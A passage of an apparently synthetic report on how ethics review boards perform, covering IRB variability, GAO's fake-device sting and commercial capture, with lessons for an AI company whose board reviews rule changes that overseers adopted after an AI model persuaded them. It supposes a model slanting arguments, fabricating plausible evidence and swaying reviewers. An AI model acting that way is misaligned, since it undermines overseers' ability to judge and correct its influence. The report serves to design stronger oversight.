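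Critics object that the law denies families due process. A hospital-appointed committee decides whether the hospital may stop treatment, and the family has no ordinary appeal on the merits. A court considered this objection in the case of Tinslee Lewis, a baby with severe heart and lung disease at Cook Children's Medical Center in Fort Worth. In October 2019 the hospital's committee agreed with her doctors that continuing treatment was inappropriate. Her mother sued, and in July 2020 a state appeals court found that she had shown a probable right to relief on her due-process claim. The court ordered the hospital to keep treating the child while the case continued. Lewis went home in 2022. She would very probably have died in 2019 if the hospital had acted on the committee's decision, though her survival doesn't settle whether the treatment was worth the suffering it involved.

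Defenders of the law say that doctors should not have to inflict painful treatment that they believe cannot help. They also point out that families get notice, a hearing, a written decision and a search for another provider, whereas a hospital in a state without such a law might reach the same decision with no set procedure. This is a good argument for having a procedure, but a weaker one for letting the hospital's own committee make the final decision, which the 2023 amendments did not change.

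A company that gave a board binding power over its AI decisions would face the same objection from the people affected. It would have to say who could challenge the board and on what grounds. The Texas experience also suggests that the board's approval should not automatically excuse the people who asked for it. If it did, they would have a strong reason to want approval and much less reason to keep checking the decision.

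### Who would ask for a review?

IRB review is compulsory, but ethics consultants review only the cases people bring them, and many people never bring one. Among the San Diego doctors who had never requested a consultation, 41.1% said they had never felt the need for help. Among the nurses who had never requested one, 16.9% thought the attending physician would not agree, compared with 2.7% of those doctors, though the hospital did not require the attending physician's permission. In the Taiwanese trial, where the units encouraged nurses to request consultations, nurses made 37 of the 62 requests.

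Relying on requests would work even less well for decisions made after AI persuasion, though this is an inference. Hospital staff usually call a consultant because they disagree or are unsure. The team in the dosage case is unanimous and confident, so no one feels a need for help, and the more persuasive the model was, the less likely anyone is to ask. A company would have to make review automatic whenever a model had argued for the change, which is closer to how IRBs work. *Impact of Mandatory Clinical Ethics Consultation for Neurocritically Ill Patients* describes a similar approach in medicine. It would still be worth letting anyone at the company ask for a review, since a junior engineer who doubts a rule change is in much the same position as the nurse who thinks the surgeon won't listen.

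A company could usefully adopt consultation's practice of hearing people in person. Unlike an IRB member reading a written protocol, a consultant can ask the bus driver's nurse a question when the doctor is out of the room, or notice that the daughter hesitates when she describes what her father wanted. In the dosage case, a consultant could speak to each member of the team separately and ask which facts they had checked and which they had only heard from the model. She could also interview some carers, but she would never meet most of the people affected. Giving the model a fair hearing is a problem, because it might persuade the reviewer too.

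## Would two committees reach the same verdict?

Two boards that review the same proposal can disagree about whether to allow it, what to change, or how closely to examine it. Studies of boards that review human research mostly document disagreement about what to change. The clearest evidence of opposite verdicts comes from committees that review animal experiments.

### One study, many boards

When several hospitals joined the same study, each hospital's IRB traditionally reviewed the protocol for itself, so researchers could compare the responses. *Variability among institutional review boards' decisions* (Silverman, Hull and Sugarman, 2001) compared how 16 IRBs responded to a trial in patients with acute lung injury. The trial compared the usual ventilator setting with one that pushed less air into the lungs at each breath.

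One IRB waived the requirement for informed consent, five let the researchers obtain it by telephone, and three let them enrol prisoners. Only three of the 16 approved consent forms contained every basic element that the federal rules list. Six lacked one element, four lacked two, one lacked three and two lacked four. The forms' reading levels ranged from eighth grade to beyond high school.

All 16 IRBs belonged to institutions taking part in the trial, and a hospital whose board had refused the study would probably not have taken part. The comparison is therefore good evidence about the terms on which boards approve a study, but almost no evidence about how often they would refuse one.

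The conditions a board attaches to its approval can matter nearly as much as the verdict. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* (Rice, 2011) cites a study of cancer care by Schneider and colleagues that involved 65 institutions. IRBs at Harvard, RAND and the National Cancer Institute had already approved the protocol and consent form, but 20 local boards required changes to the protocol and 35 to the form. Six boards approved the study but told the researchers to get the agreement of a patient's doctor before contacting the patient. This let any doctor who disliked the study keep his patients out, and it severely limited recruitment.

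Boards seem to ask for changes to consent forms more often than to research protocols. In a 2001 study by Stair and colleagues, IRBs at 44 US centres reviewed the same asthma trial. Of those boards, 91% wanted changes to the consent form and 43% to the protocol, according to Kästner, Behre and colleagues (2015) in *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations*.

Kästner and colleagues did their own comparison of 34 boards in Germany and one in Austria. They submitted a plan to screen children for Fabry disease, a rare inherited illness, to 19 boards, and a trial of a device that removes clots from stroke patients to the other 16. No board objected to either study. Eleven boards requested no changes to the children's study, while eight wanted a different consent form for the stroke trial. Of the 65 changes to consent documents that boards requested, 23 concerned readability and grammar, and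 only two concerned the risks of the intervention.

The boards did not reach their broadly similar verdicts separately. The researchers obtained approval from the board at the coordinating site before approaching the others. In each study, two boards accepted an earlier decision. The coordinating boards requested 19 and 15 changes, and no later board requested more than ten. The first review may have fixed most of the problems, or later boards may have relied on it. An AI company that wanted an independent second opinion on a rule change would have to withhold the first board's opinion from the second.

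Boards also disagree about how much review a study needs. Kästner and colleagues cite a genetic study of cystic fibrosis by McWilliams and colleagues, which went to 31 US IRBs. Twenty-four gave it a full review, while seven decided that it posed only minimal risk and used expedited review. So the same proposal could go to the full board at one hospital and to a single reviewer with no power to reject it at another.

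None of these figures shows one board refusing a study that another approved. Boards may largely agree about what is acceptable, or they may refuse studies so rarely that they have few chances to contradict each other.

### When 91% agreement is almost none

Suppose two boards review the same 200 proposals, and each approves 95% of them and refuses ten. Only one proposal is refused by both, yet the boards give the same verdict on 182, or 91%. They would still agree on about 181 if each chose its ten refusals at random.

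Statisticians correct for this with a measure called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when two reviewers always agree, 0 when they agree only as often as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less often than that. In the example, the probability that both boards approve by chance is 0.95 × 0.95, or 0.9025, and that both refuse is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.0025. Chance agreement is therefore 0.905, and kappa is (0.91 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.05. If the boards had refused five of the same proposals instead of one, their agreement would have risen only to 95%, but kappa would have risen to about 0.47.

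Real reviewers can agree less often than these two boards but still show more agreement after correcting for chance. Cicchetti (1993) examined pairs of independent reviews of 996 manuscripts sent to a psychology journal in *The Reliability of Peer Review for Manuscript and Grant Submissions*. The two reviewers agreed on 65.4% of the manuscripts. Chance alone would have produced 54.1% agreement, so kappa was 0.24.

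Kappa is unstable when refusals are rare. One more shared refusal would raise the two boards' kappa from 0.05 to about 0.16. A company whose board refused only a few changes a year could learn little from kappa and would do better to read the disputed cases.

### Animal research: a second committee looks again

US institutions that experiment on animals must have a committee to review the work. Plous and Herzog (2001), in *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, recruited 50 of these committees at random. Each submitted three protocols on animal behaviour that it had recently reviewed, and another committee in the study reviewed them again. Across the 150 protocols, the two committees' approval decisions were statistically unrelated. In most cases where one committee turned a protocol down, the other approved it.

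According to Rice, the home committees had approved almost all the protocols, while the other committees approved only a small percentage. He also quotes Plous and Herzog's finding that the committees' agreement was no better than chance, even for painful or fatal procedures.

The second committees may have been harsher because of the study's design. They had no colleague to disappoint, and their verdicts had no effect. They may also have been unable to ask the researcher what an unclear passage meant. Plous and Herzog acknowledged this bias towards harshness but said it did not fully explain the results, according to a summary in *Animal Welfare* (2001). That seems right, since a committee that was merely stricter should still have turned down the weakest protocols first. But if the home committees refused hardly any protocols, the second committees had few refusals to match.

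The reviewers also judged 61% of the protocols to be hard to understand, poorly designed or unconvincing about the type and number of animals. The home committees must have relied on something besides the text when they approved such protocols. They may have known the laboratory well and asked good questions, or they may have trusted a colleague.

Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, notes that Plous and Herzog's committees disagreed significantly on every aspect of the protocols except how much pain to expect, the only one for which they had detailed classification criteria. Varga also describes a 1989 study in which Rebecca Dresser gave four hypothetical protocols to 32 committees. They generally agreed that the experiments should be refined to reduce pain and distress, but agreed less about how to assess whether using the animals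 was justified.

An AI company could borrow the idea of a detailed scale. Reviewers of the dosage rule might grade the worst injury a wrong answer could cause, with a worked example for each grade. This would probably bring their estimates of harm closer together. A scale would not answer whether relief for many patients justifies a rare overdose, which is more like the question that divided Dresser's committees.

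### The same needle, different risks

A short definition does much less than a detailed scale to help committees reach the same verdict. In research on children, much depends on how boards apply the Common Rule's definition of minimal risk, which compares a study's risks with those of daily life, because an IRB cannot approve a study that offers the children no prospect of direct benefit if its risk is more than a "minor increase" over minimal.

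For *How Do Institutional Review Boards Apply the Federal Risk and Benefit Standards* (2004), Shah, Whittle and colleagues telephoned 188 IRB chairs in 2002, 84% of those eligible. They asked them to rate procedures performed on healthy 11-year-olds purely for research. Some chairs answered "don't know", so some rows below do not add up to 100%.

| Procedure | Minimal risk | Minor increase | More than a minor increase |
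|---|---|---|---|
| One blood draw | 81% | 17% | 1% |
| MRI scan without sedation | 48% | 35% | 9% |
| Confidential survey about sexual activity | 44% | 29% | 19% |
| Allergy skin test | 23% | 43% | 27% |
| Electromyography, a test of muscle activity | 9% | 44% | 41% |
| Drug study with a 1 in 100,000 risk of death | 7% | 30% | 59% |
| Lumbar puncture without sedation | 2% | 16% | 78% |

The chairs came fairly close to agreeing on the blood draw and the lumbar puncture. For procedures in between, a child's chance of being asked to join a study could depend on the hospital. 53% of the chairs put the muscle test in a category that a board could approve, while 41% put it in the one that a board could not.

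The drug study is the most interesting case because the chairs could not have been disagreeing about the facts. The question stated the risk of death and ruled out other side effects. Shah and colleagues say that a child faces roughly the same risk of death on one car trip across town in rush hour, an ordinary part of daily life. Some chairs may have felt that the car trip benefits the child while the drug does not. That is a sensible moral distinction, but it concerns whether the risk is worth taking, and the chairs were asked how large the risk is.

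Individual chairs gave these opinions by telephone. A full board might have corrected an eccentric rating, but it might also have deferred to it, since Stark saw unanimous votes from boards whose members had disagreed widely at first.

### One patient, two ethics teams

There is much less evidence about hospital ethics consultation. In *Clinical Ethics Consultation*, Nagao, Aulisio and colleagues (2008) gave the same case to two pairs, one from the United States and one from Japan, each made up of a physician and an ethicist. Each pair wrote a joint recommendation as if the case had happened in their own country.

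The patient was a fictional 92-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease who could no longer swallow and kept pulling out her feeding tube. Her doctors wanted to put a tube through the wall of her abdomen into her stomach. Her daughter-in-law, who had cared for her, said that food had been the patient's great pleasure and that she should have no more invasive treatment. A grandson living abroad thought the operation would be acceptable if it stopped her from starving.

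The American team recommended comfort care only and wanted the staff to try again to reach the grandson. The Japanese team recommended an intravenous drip and exploring ways to help her eat by mouth, and did not think it important to contact the grandson. Neither team recommended the operation that her doctors wanted.

Some of this disagreement is easy to defend, because a consultant who ignored local law would give bad advice. The American physician thought that a grandson would have greater legal standing than a daughter-in-law in the United States, while the Japanese experts saw no legal barrier to letting the daughter-in-law decide.

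The teams also disagreed about whether the woman was dying. One Japanese expert thought she might live two or three more years with artificial feeding, while the Americans cited evidence that it does not prolong life at that stage. Research could in principle settle that dispute, and the answer would be the same in both countries. The American physician also gave a personal reason for calling the tube pointless: "I would not want this, number one." The patient's own wishes were unclear, and his preferences were no evidence of them.

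The study included only two people from each country, so it can show how consultants come to disagree but not how often. Each pair answered jointly, so it also doesn't show how much two American hospitals would differ. Consultants often describe a range of acceptable options, so two of them can emphasise different choices without contradicting each other.

### Is variation a good thing?

In Harvard Medical School's *Is IRB variability really a bad thing?*, Griffen Allen defends differences between boards on two grounds. First, boards have local knowledge. A board that mainly serves active soldiers may take the loss of strenuous exercise more seriously than one that mainly serves elderly people, and both may be right about their own patients. Second, moral disagreement can be reasonable. Careful people weigh risks differently, and Allen sees no reason to expect people with different values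 to reach the same conclusions.

If local knowledge explained most of the variation, boards would differ mainly where their patients differ, and the changes they demand would reflect local conditions. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Five of the IRBs in the lung trial allowed consent by telephone, which a hospital has good reason to do if its patients' relatives live far away.

Most of this evidence fits poorly with the idea that boards differ because they serve different communities. Thirteen of those 16 consent forms omitted elements that the regulations require, and no community needs such omissions. Shah and colleagues asked every chair about the same healthy 11-year-old, so there was no local population to take into account. Neither the type of institution a board belonged to nor its chair's profession or experience predicted the chair's risk ratings. Age did, with chairs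 of 60 or over more likely than those under 50 to put several procedures in a lower risk category. Rice also cites a Parkinson's disease trial in which 76% of the changes that local boards made to the consent form were the institution's standard wording.

Klitzman attributed much of the difference between IRBs to their histories and personalities. *Analysis of Animal Research Ethics Committee Membership at American Institutions* (Hansen, Goodman and Chandna, 2012) summarises earlier work on animal committees, which found that members disagreed about their own role and the committee's authority, and that personal and political dynamics shaped decisions. Goodman worked for the campaign group People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals, so this is a critic's summary, but it matches what Klitzman heard from people who run IRBs.

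Moral disagreement is harder to rule out as an explanation. The chairs who split over the drug study may have disagreed about what adults may do to a child for the sake of knowledge. But a family at one of those hospitals would see only the board's verdict, not its reasons. Allen accepts that variation looks arbitrary when boards keep their reasons private, and suggests that boards routinely review one another's decisions and open them to public comment. That would help separate principled disagreements from accidents. He also accepts that some variation comes from ignorance of the rules.

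The argument from local knowledge would be weaker for a board that reviewed decisions made after AI persuasion, though this is an inference, since none of these writers discusses AI. The dosage rule applies to every carer who asks the model, wherever they live. Night nursing may be good in one country and absent in another. That difference is a reason for one board to hear from carers in both places, or for the company to write two rules, but it does not justify a verdict that depends on which board got the case. If two careful boards disagreed on moral grounds, the company would at least know that the model's argument was less conclusive than its own team had thought.

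### Choosing a lenient board

Inconsistency between boards also gives applicants a reason to look for the one most likely to approve their study. Allen warns that pressure to publish and financial conflicts can create a market for IRBs that understate risks and overstate benefits. Shah and colleagues found a hint that boards differ in this way. Under federal guidance, payment for taking part is not a benefit of research, yet 10% of the chairs they surveyed counted it as a direct benefit to the child. The odds of doing so were 3.57 times as high for chairs of independent IRBs as for chairs of boards attached to an institution. However, the survey included only 21 chairs of independent IRBs, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.13 to 11.29, so the true difference could be small. A US government test with a fictitious medical device later provided more direct evidence that commercial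 boards can reach opposite verdicts.

Even honest overseers would be tempted to ask another board once they had been persuaded. The team in the dosage case believes patients are in pain because of a bad rule. If a board refuses the change, the team will probably think the board made a mistake, and asking another board will seem like a way to correct it.

The harm from this is easy to underestimate. In the earlier made-up example, overseers accepted 40 good changes and 40 bad ones, and a board then approved 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Suppose several boards like this one make their mistakes independently.

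| Procedure | Good changes approved | Bad changes approved | Share of approved changes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| One board decides | 36 | 12 | 75% |
| The team may try a second board after a refusal | about 40 | about 20 | 66% |
| The team may try up to three boards | about 40 | about 26 | 60% |
| Two boards must both approve | about 32 | about 4 | 90% |

Allowing three chances at approval removes more than half of the protection against bad changes, even though no individual board becomes more lenient. Requiring two approvals increases that protection, but it blocks about eight good changes instead of four.

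Assuming that the boards make mistakes independently is optimistic. Boards that read the same transcript might all miss the carer who misreads a decimal point, and so agree on the wrong verdict. Any two boards in the table would give the same verdict on 70% of the changes, which gives a kappa of about 0.38, yet each board is useful. A much higher kappa could mean that the boards had better judgement, or only that the same argument had convinced them all.

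A company could remove much of the temptation to look for a more lenient board by assigning cases to boards at random and attaching any earlier refusal to a resubmitted proposal. When it plans a second opinion, however, the second board shouldn't see the first board's opinion, so the company would need separate rules for planned second opinions and appeals. Overseers who find new facts after a refusal should be able to present them, but only to the board that refused, because its members know what they have already heard.

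## Do review boards stop what they should stop?

IRBs appear to refuse few studies outright, but good counts are scarce. Boards tell the US registry of IRBs roughly how many active protocols they oversee, but not how many they have refused. Even those numbers are unreliable. GAO found that one organisation had reported the combined total for its eight boards as the count for each board.

*Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* describes a study by Lidz and colleagues, who documented 104 reviews by 20 IRB panels at 10 large medical institutions. The panels asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of the reviews, and they often asked for changes to the research design as well.

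Most of the American boards that reviewed the asthma trial responded in much the same way. Boards usually seem to approve a study on the condition that the researcher changes something, though these figures don't show how often they refuse.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Suppose a hospital's IRB approves 98 of every 100 studies. It may be rubber-stamping them, but a careful board could have the same record, because researchers know roughly what a board will object to. The nurse with the morphine study can limit the number of doses in each house before she applies, and a colleague with a hopeless idea may never write it up. This is an inference about how researchers probably behave, not a finding. If many do behave this way, a strict board prevents most harm by leading researchers to change or drop harmful studies before they apply, so its strictness results in fewer refusals.

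A board can also turn a bad study into a good one by requiring changes, and its records will then show an approval. Researchers withdraw other bad studies after a hostile first response from the board.

Members' discussions before they approve a study are better evidence of scrutiny, and Lidz and colleagues found worrying gaps in them. In 21% of the reviews of studies with more than minimal risk, the panels did not address ways to reduce that risk. In half of the reviews, they did not compare risks with benefits. Some protocols excluded a group of people without explaining why, and the panels did not discuss 60% of these exclusions. The Common Rule's criteria for approval include all of these matters.

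Board members may have considered a problem even if they didn't discuss it in the meeting. A primary reviewer, for instance, may have read the safety plan beforehand, found it adequate and had nothing to add. But the contrast with the 88% is hard to explain this way. Anyone on a board can improve the wording of a consent form, whereas judging whether a risk is worth taking requires expertise and may start an argument.

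### Three boards and a device that did not exist

Between January 2008 and March 2009, at the request of a congressional subcommittee, GAO sent review boards a bad proposal to see whether they would stop it. *Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009), the testimony of the official who ran GAO's special investigations, describes what happened.

Investigators with no medical expertise invented a company, gave it a mailbox for an address, and made up a device to help women heal after surgery. They took the details from the internet, left parts of the protocol vague, and forged a CV and a medical licence for the lead researcher. The device matched several of the FDA's examples of "significant risk" devices, which could seriously harm a patient. A company normally needs permission from both the FDA and an IRB before it tests such a device on people. The investigators avoided needing the FDA's permission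 by claiming that it had already cleared the device for sale.

They then searched online for independent IRBs and picked three that required relatively little initial paperwork. All contact during the reviews was by email or fax.

The first board discussed the study at a full meeting and asked for minor edits, including a consent form simple enough for a fifth-grade reader. After the investigators rewrote the form, the board approved the study by seven votes to none. According to the minutes, members thought the device "probably very safe" and saw no need for a risk assessment, because they accepted the claim that the FDA had cleared it. A quick search of the FDA's online database would have found no evidence of this. The board also approved the study without seeing the results of animal tests mentioned in the protocol. It advertised its speed and a "triple check" for quality, and had approved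 drug trials for major pharmaceutical companies.

The second board asked for the results of the animal tests. Its manager later told GAO that she had worried about infection and possibly sepsis, and an employee called the protocol "awful". The third board asked for the diagram on which the researcher would mark his incisions, and asked when and where parts of the study would take place. Its members voted unanimously to reject the study. One of them, who said he had reviewed protocols there for 15 years, called it the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board".

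The investigators could not answer the two boards' questions and withdrew the protocol. None of the three boards had queried the forged CV or licence.

In April 2009 the FDA sent a warning letter to the board that had approved the device. The board agreed not to review new FDA-regulated studies or let new subjects join ongoing ones, and GAO reports that it later closed.

One approval from three boards is too little data to estimate a failure rate. Even if GAO had chosen the boards at random, the result would be compatible with a true approval rate anywhere between about 1% and 91%. GAO instead chose boards with light paperwork, which may also do lighter reviews. All three were independent IRBs, so the test gives no information about boards at universities or hospitals.

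But the test showed that a working board with serious clients could approve a dangerous-looking study because of a false claim that anyone could have checked. It is also a clear case of one board approving what others refused, which the comparisons of IRBs in the previous section lacked. GAO did not verify what the other two boards said about the dangers, but approval was still a mistake because nobody had shown that the device was safe.

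The first board could have rejected the study without detecting the fraud. IRBs have to trust most of what researchers send them, and the other two boards missed the forgeries too, but those two still turned the study down because it lacked evidence of safety.

That is encouraging for reviewing decisions made after AI persuasion, though applying it there is an inference. Reviewers may be unable to tell that a model has slanted its argument, but they can still ask for the evidence a sound argument would need. In the dosage case, they could ask how often carers misread a dose. They should also be suspicious of any claim that seems to make the rest of the review unnecessary. If the team said the model already checked every dose against a hospital database, reviewers might stop worrying about decimal points, so someone should test that claim before the vote.

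GAO's investigators gave up because inventing the animal results and the diagram would have taken time and technical knowledge. A capable AI system could write a plausible animal study in minutes, so reviewers would need evidence that came from neither the system nor the overseers it had persuaded.

Hurried review was already an old complaint by 2009. Kutz cites a 1996 GAO report that found some IRBs spending only one or two minutes on each review, often looking mainly at the consent form. In 1998 the HHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, concluded that IRBs were reviewing too many protocols too quickly. These findings are about 30 years old, and institutions and regulators have since tried to reform the system, so they are poor evidence about boards today.

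GAO also created a fake IRB, with invented officers, and advertised "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol, seeking approval to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five other companies enquired. GAO's investigators could have approved the clinic without registering with any federal agency, because the trial was privately funded and involved no FDA-regulated products. They told the company that they could not help and destroyed its documents.

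HHS registered the fake board when GAO applied. It also accepted an assurance from the fake device company, which had named the fake board as its reviewer. An assurance is a promise to follow the research rules, and an organisation must make one before it can receive federal money for human research. Three HHS employees were handling about 300 registrations and 300 assurance applications a month, and officials said they did not check whether the contents were true.

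Representatives of one board that rejected the device said the assurance number on the company's website had given the company credibility. The responsible HHS office later warned on its web pages that registration does not indicate a board's competence. An AI company's board could create the same false comfort if engineers or customers treated its approval as proof that a change was safe.

### How much an approval tells you

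Suppose 10% of the proposals a board receives are bad, and the board refuses 30% of the bad ones and 2% of the good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, it approves 70 of the 100 bad ones and 882 of the 900 good ones. So 70 of the 952 approved proposals, or 7.4%, are bad, not much better than the 10% the board started with. If the board instead refused 90% of the bad proposals, only 10 of the 892 it approved would be bad, or 1.1%.

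The general formula is:

share of approved proposals that are bad = b(1 − r) ÷ [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)(1 − g)]

Here b is the share of submitted proposals that are bad, r is the share of bad proposals the board refuses, and g is the share of good proposals it refuses.

The table adds two more imaginary boards. One refuses 5% of proposals at random. The other refuses the same proposals as the 30% board but also requires changes that fix 50 of the 70 bad proposals it approves.

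| Board | Approval rate | Share of approved proposals that are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses 5% of everything at random | 95.0% | 10.0% |
| Refuses 30% of bad and 2% of good proposals | 95.2% | 7.4% |
| Refuses the same ones, and repairs 50 bad ones | 95.2% | 2.1% |
| Refuses 90% of bad and 2% of good proposals | 89.2% | 1.1% |

The first three boards have almost the same approval rate, yet an approval from the third is far more reliable than one from the first. An outsider could not distinguish the second from the third by counting refusals. But the approval rate does limit what refusal alone can achieve. If 10% of the proposals a board receives are bad, and it approves 95% of all proposals without repairing any, at least half of the bad ones get through.

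An approval is also less reliable when more of the proposals are bad. In the made-up example from the start of the report, half of the changes that overseers wanted after AI persuasion were bad. Of the changes approved by the 30% board, 42% would be bad, and even with the 90% board, 9% would be. A company could hire excellent reviewers from a hospital IRB and still get much less reliable approvals than the hospital did, because AI persuasion had led to a larger share of bad proposals.

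### What nobody has measured

Nobody knows b, r or g for real IRBs. Abbott and Grady (2011), in *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs*, found 43 empirical studies of American boards, none of which evaluated whether the boards were effective. *Some reflections on evaluating institutional review board effectiveness* (2015) explains that more studies of membership, staffing, review times and consistency cannot show whether boards protect people unless the researchers also collect data on what happens to those people.

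Boards sometimes fail. Kutz describes a 47-year-old man who died in 2002 during a trial of an antipsychotic drug at a research centre in Texas, after 22 days of symptoms that included fever, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. The drug's warning label listed some of these side effects, but the IRB had not made sure that participants knew about them. We can't tell from such cases how often boards fail, and there are no matching examples of success, because nobody can identify a person who would have died in a study that a board stopped.

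Federal regulators had not assessed the boards' effectiveness by 2023, even though the HHS inspector general had suggested work on it as early as 1998. GAO cites the lack of a validated measure and a shortage of money for the research. A board is also only one of several safeguards, so if nobody is hurt in a trial, the credit may belong to a careful investigator or sponsor. When agencies revised the Common Rule, they considered a central database of harms to study participants, but they dropped it after many commenters doubted that the numbers would be a valid measure.

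Regulators inspect boards mainly to see whether they follow the rules. Between 2010 and 2021, the FDA averaged 133 inspections a year, and 96% ended without regulatory action, including some that found objectionable practices too minor for the FDA to act on. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), the part of HHS that oversees research under the Common Rule, averaged seven inspections a year and found that the IRB had broken the rules in 52% of the routine ones.

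The two rates can't be compared because the agencies use different thresholds and OHRP's rate comes from very few inspections. Both rates also measure compliance, and the most common problems in the FDA's letters were poor minutes and missing written procedures. A board could fix both problems and still approve the same studies. Some of OHRP's findings were more serious, such as boards approving research without enough information about the risks.

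The closest thing to evidence about outcomes comes from the VA's 107 research facilities. In *Protecting human subjects participating in research*, Tsan and Puglisi (2023) used audits from 2010 to 2021 to track five measures. The most important was the number of serious, unanticipated harms that the research had caused or probably caused. Auditors found 25 across 2,102 protocols in 2010 (1.19 per 100) and 13 across 3,540 in 2021 (0.37 per 100). Such harms caused only four deaths in the whole period. Tsan and Puglisi concluded that the VA's protections appeared to be effective and had improved.

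The low numbers are good news for the VA's patients, but the case for improvement is weaker than the headline fall of 70% suggests. Much depends on which years one compares, because the rate had already dropped to 0.40 in 2012, then rose to 1.13 in 2015 and was 1.09 in 2018. The share of consent forms that were missing or unsigned also rose from 0.03% in 2016 to 0.39% in 2021, slightly above the initial 0.36%, although Tsan and Puglisi say that none of the measures deteriorated.

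A bigger difficulty is that boards exist partly to stop studies whose known risks are too high, but the main measure counts only unanticipated harms. If a board approved a trial with a high known risk of kidney failure, and the consent form mentioned that risk, patients could suffer kidney failure without adding to the count. The IRBs themselves also decided which harms were unanticipated and related to the research.

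There was no comparison with unreviewed research, either. Tsan and Puglisi say the ideal study would randomly assign similar projects to IRB review or no review and count the harms in each group. They rule it out because the Common Rule forbids most unreviewed research, no accepted measure of protection exists, and running such research could be unethical. Comparing past studies with and without review might be possible, but they expect it would be a major and expensive undertaking.

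### What regulators have done since 2023

In its 2023 report, GAO recommended that HHS bring people together to examine ways to measure review boards' effectiveness and adopt them where appropriate. The options included sending boards mock protocols, having members of other boards audit their meetings, and asking research participants whether they felt protected.

HHS held the meetings. It consulted the Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised in October 2023 that, in the short term, the best way to ensure and measure effectiveness was to use existing standards, including inspections, accreditation and peer review. The committee also called for grants to find better methods. In October 2024, OHRP and the FDA held a public meeting at which experts discussed four possible approaches.

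GAO then closed the recommendation as implemented, although it notes that HHS had not adopted any new approach. That was generous, because the recommendation also asked HHS to put suitable methods into practice. Regulators still have no measurement of whether boards protect people, though they now have a better list of ways to measure it.

GAO's other three recommendations, on inspections and the accuracy of the registry, were still open in December 2025. OHRP said that staff cuts had slowed its work. The FDA calculated that inspecting every IRB once every five years would take more than 300 routine inspections a year, about three times as many as it was doing. It decided to focus on independent IRBs that review a high volume of research, and plans to inspect those at least once every five years. It is also exploring whether AI tools could help it inspect more boards. Effectiveness could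 come up again at the roundtables on IRB reform that HHS announced in June 2026.

Outside government, leaders in research oversight and ethics formed the Consortium to Advance Effective Research Ethics Oversight (AEREO) in 2018, partly to develop ways to measure how well oversight works. *The Problem*, a page on the consortium's University of Pennsylvania site, says that the burdens of ethics review are well studied but its benefits are not. A 2020 study examined the tools that institutions use to judge the quality of their boards. According to a summary by Penn LDI, the university's health economics institute, the field still needed good measures of outcomes, and researchers had yet to find out whether boards that score high on these tools protect participants better.

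An AI company could learn more about its own board than HHS knows about IRBs, although this is again an inference. It could estimate r directly by regularly slipping in test proposals with known flaws, like GAO's. If the board caught 18 of 20, the best estimate would be 90%, but with so few tests the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The company should also slip in some sound proposals, because a board that refused everything would catch every flawed one too.

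The company could run a version of the trial that Tsan and Puglisi rule out, though it could not responsibly include the dosage rule. It could take trivial changes that it can reverse at once, such as changes to the length of the model's answers, and send a random half to the board. It could then release the other half without review and compare how many in each half it later regretted.

Planted flaws, like GAO's fake device, can only test whether a board catches problems the testers already know about. A board could catch every planted flaw and still approve a change whose flaw no one at the company had noticed.

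## Who do the reviewers depend on?

A reviewer who means to be fair may still need something from the people under review, such as a fee, a salary, a colleague's goodwill or the facts of the case. Any of these needs can lead to capture, and removing one often creates another. For instance, when a university sends its studies to a commercial board, the reviewers no longer share the university's interest in grant income, but they have a reason to please it as a paying client.

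### Payment by the company under review

A drug company that hires an independent IRB chooses the board and pays for the review. Even if the fee doesn't depend on the decision, the board will want the company's next study. Suppose a client sends a board 40 studies a year at $5,000 each, and a refusal makes the client ten percentage points more likely to leave. The refusal then costs the board an expected $20,000 a year in fees, four times what it earned for that review. These numbers are invented, but any reviewer who relies on repeat business has some incentive to avoid refusals.

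A board also has a commercial reason to be careful, because a scandal could ruin it. The board that approved GAO's fake device later closed. But a client notices every refusal, while most bad approvals probably never become public.

GAO found that independent boards reviewed 48% of research on investigational drugs in 2021, up from 25% in 2012. University boards reviewed 42% in 2021. The pandemic may have inflated the independent boards' 2021 share, since it disrupted research at universities and hospitals.

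Independent boards got more work as companies funded more trials, and federal policy also sent studies their way. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds much of the country's medical research, has expected multi-site studies to use a single IRB since 2018. The Common Rule has required one for many federally supported multi-site studies since 2020. Independent boards are often chosen for these studies because they have more practice at reviewing research across many sites.

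Private equity firms, which buy companies to sell them later at a profit, backed a series of mergers. WCG formed in 2012 when two boards, Western and Copernicus Group, merged, and it had acquired four more by the time of GAO's report. Advarra formed in 2017 when Chesapeake and Schulman merged. Those two had already bought six boards between them, and Advarra then bought another three. In 2021 WCG and Advarra reviewed about 92% of the drug research that went to independent boards, or about 44% of all the drug research in GAO's data. A drug company that dislikes one of them can still take its trials to the other.

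Private equity has also given drug companies and their reviewers some of the same owners. Swissinfo's *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation from October 2025, reports that the parent company of the drugmaker Novo Nordisk invested in WCG in late 2019. Two of the parent's officials then joined WCG's board of directors. Novo Nordisk chose WCG to review 17 trials between 2012 and that investment, and has chosen it for at least 46 since. Most of the later trials tested new uses for semaglutide, the drug in Ozempic.

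The increase doesn't prove that ownership influenced the choice, because WCG was buying rival boards and the whole industry was moving towards independent review. The investigation also doesn't show that WCG reviewed these trials badly. Patients and critics cannot check whether the tie affected any decision, because the reviews are confidential.

Advarra has a similar tie. In 2022 the private equity firm Blackstone and another fund bought a majority stake in it. Blackstone also owns a company that funds drug trials, and Advarra has reviewed trials of at least ten drugs in that company's portfolio. Blackstone says it did not make operational decisions for the companies developing those drugs, and Advarra says Blackstone has never tried to influence a review.

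WCG now earns more from helping companies run their trials than from reviewing them. In a 2021 filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, it said it kept its commercial interests separate from its ethics reviews. It also warned investors that regulators might think doing both compromised the integrity of its review board's decisions.

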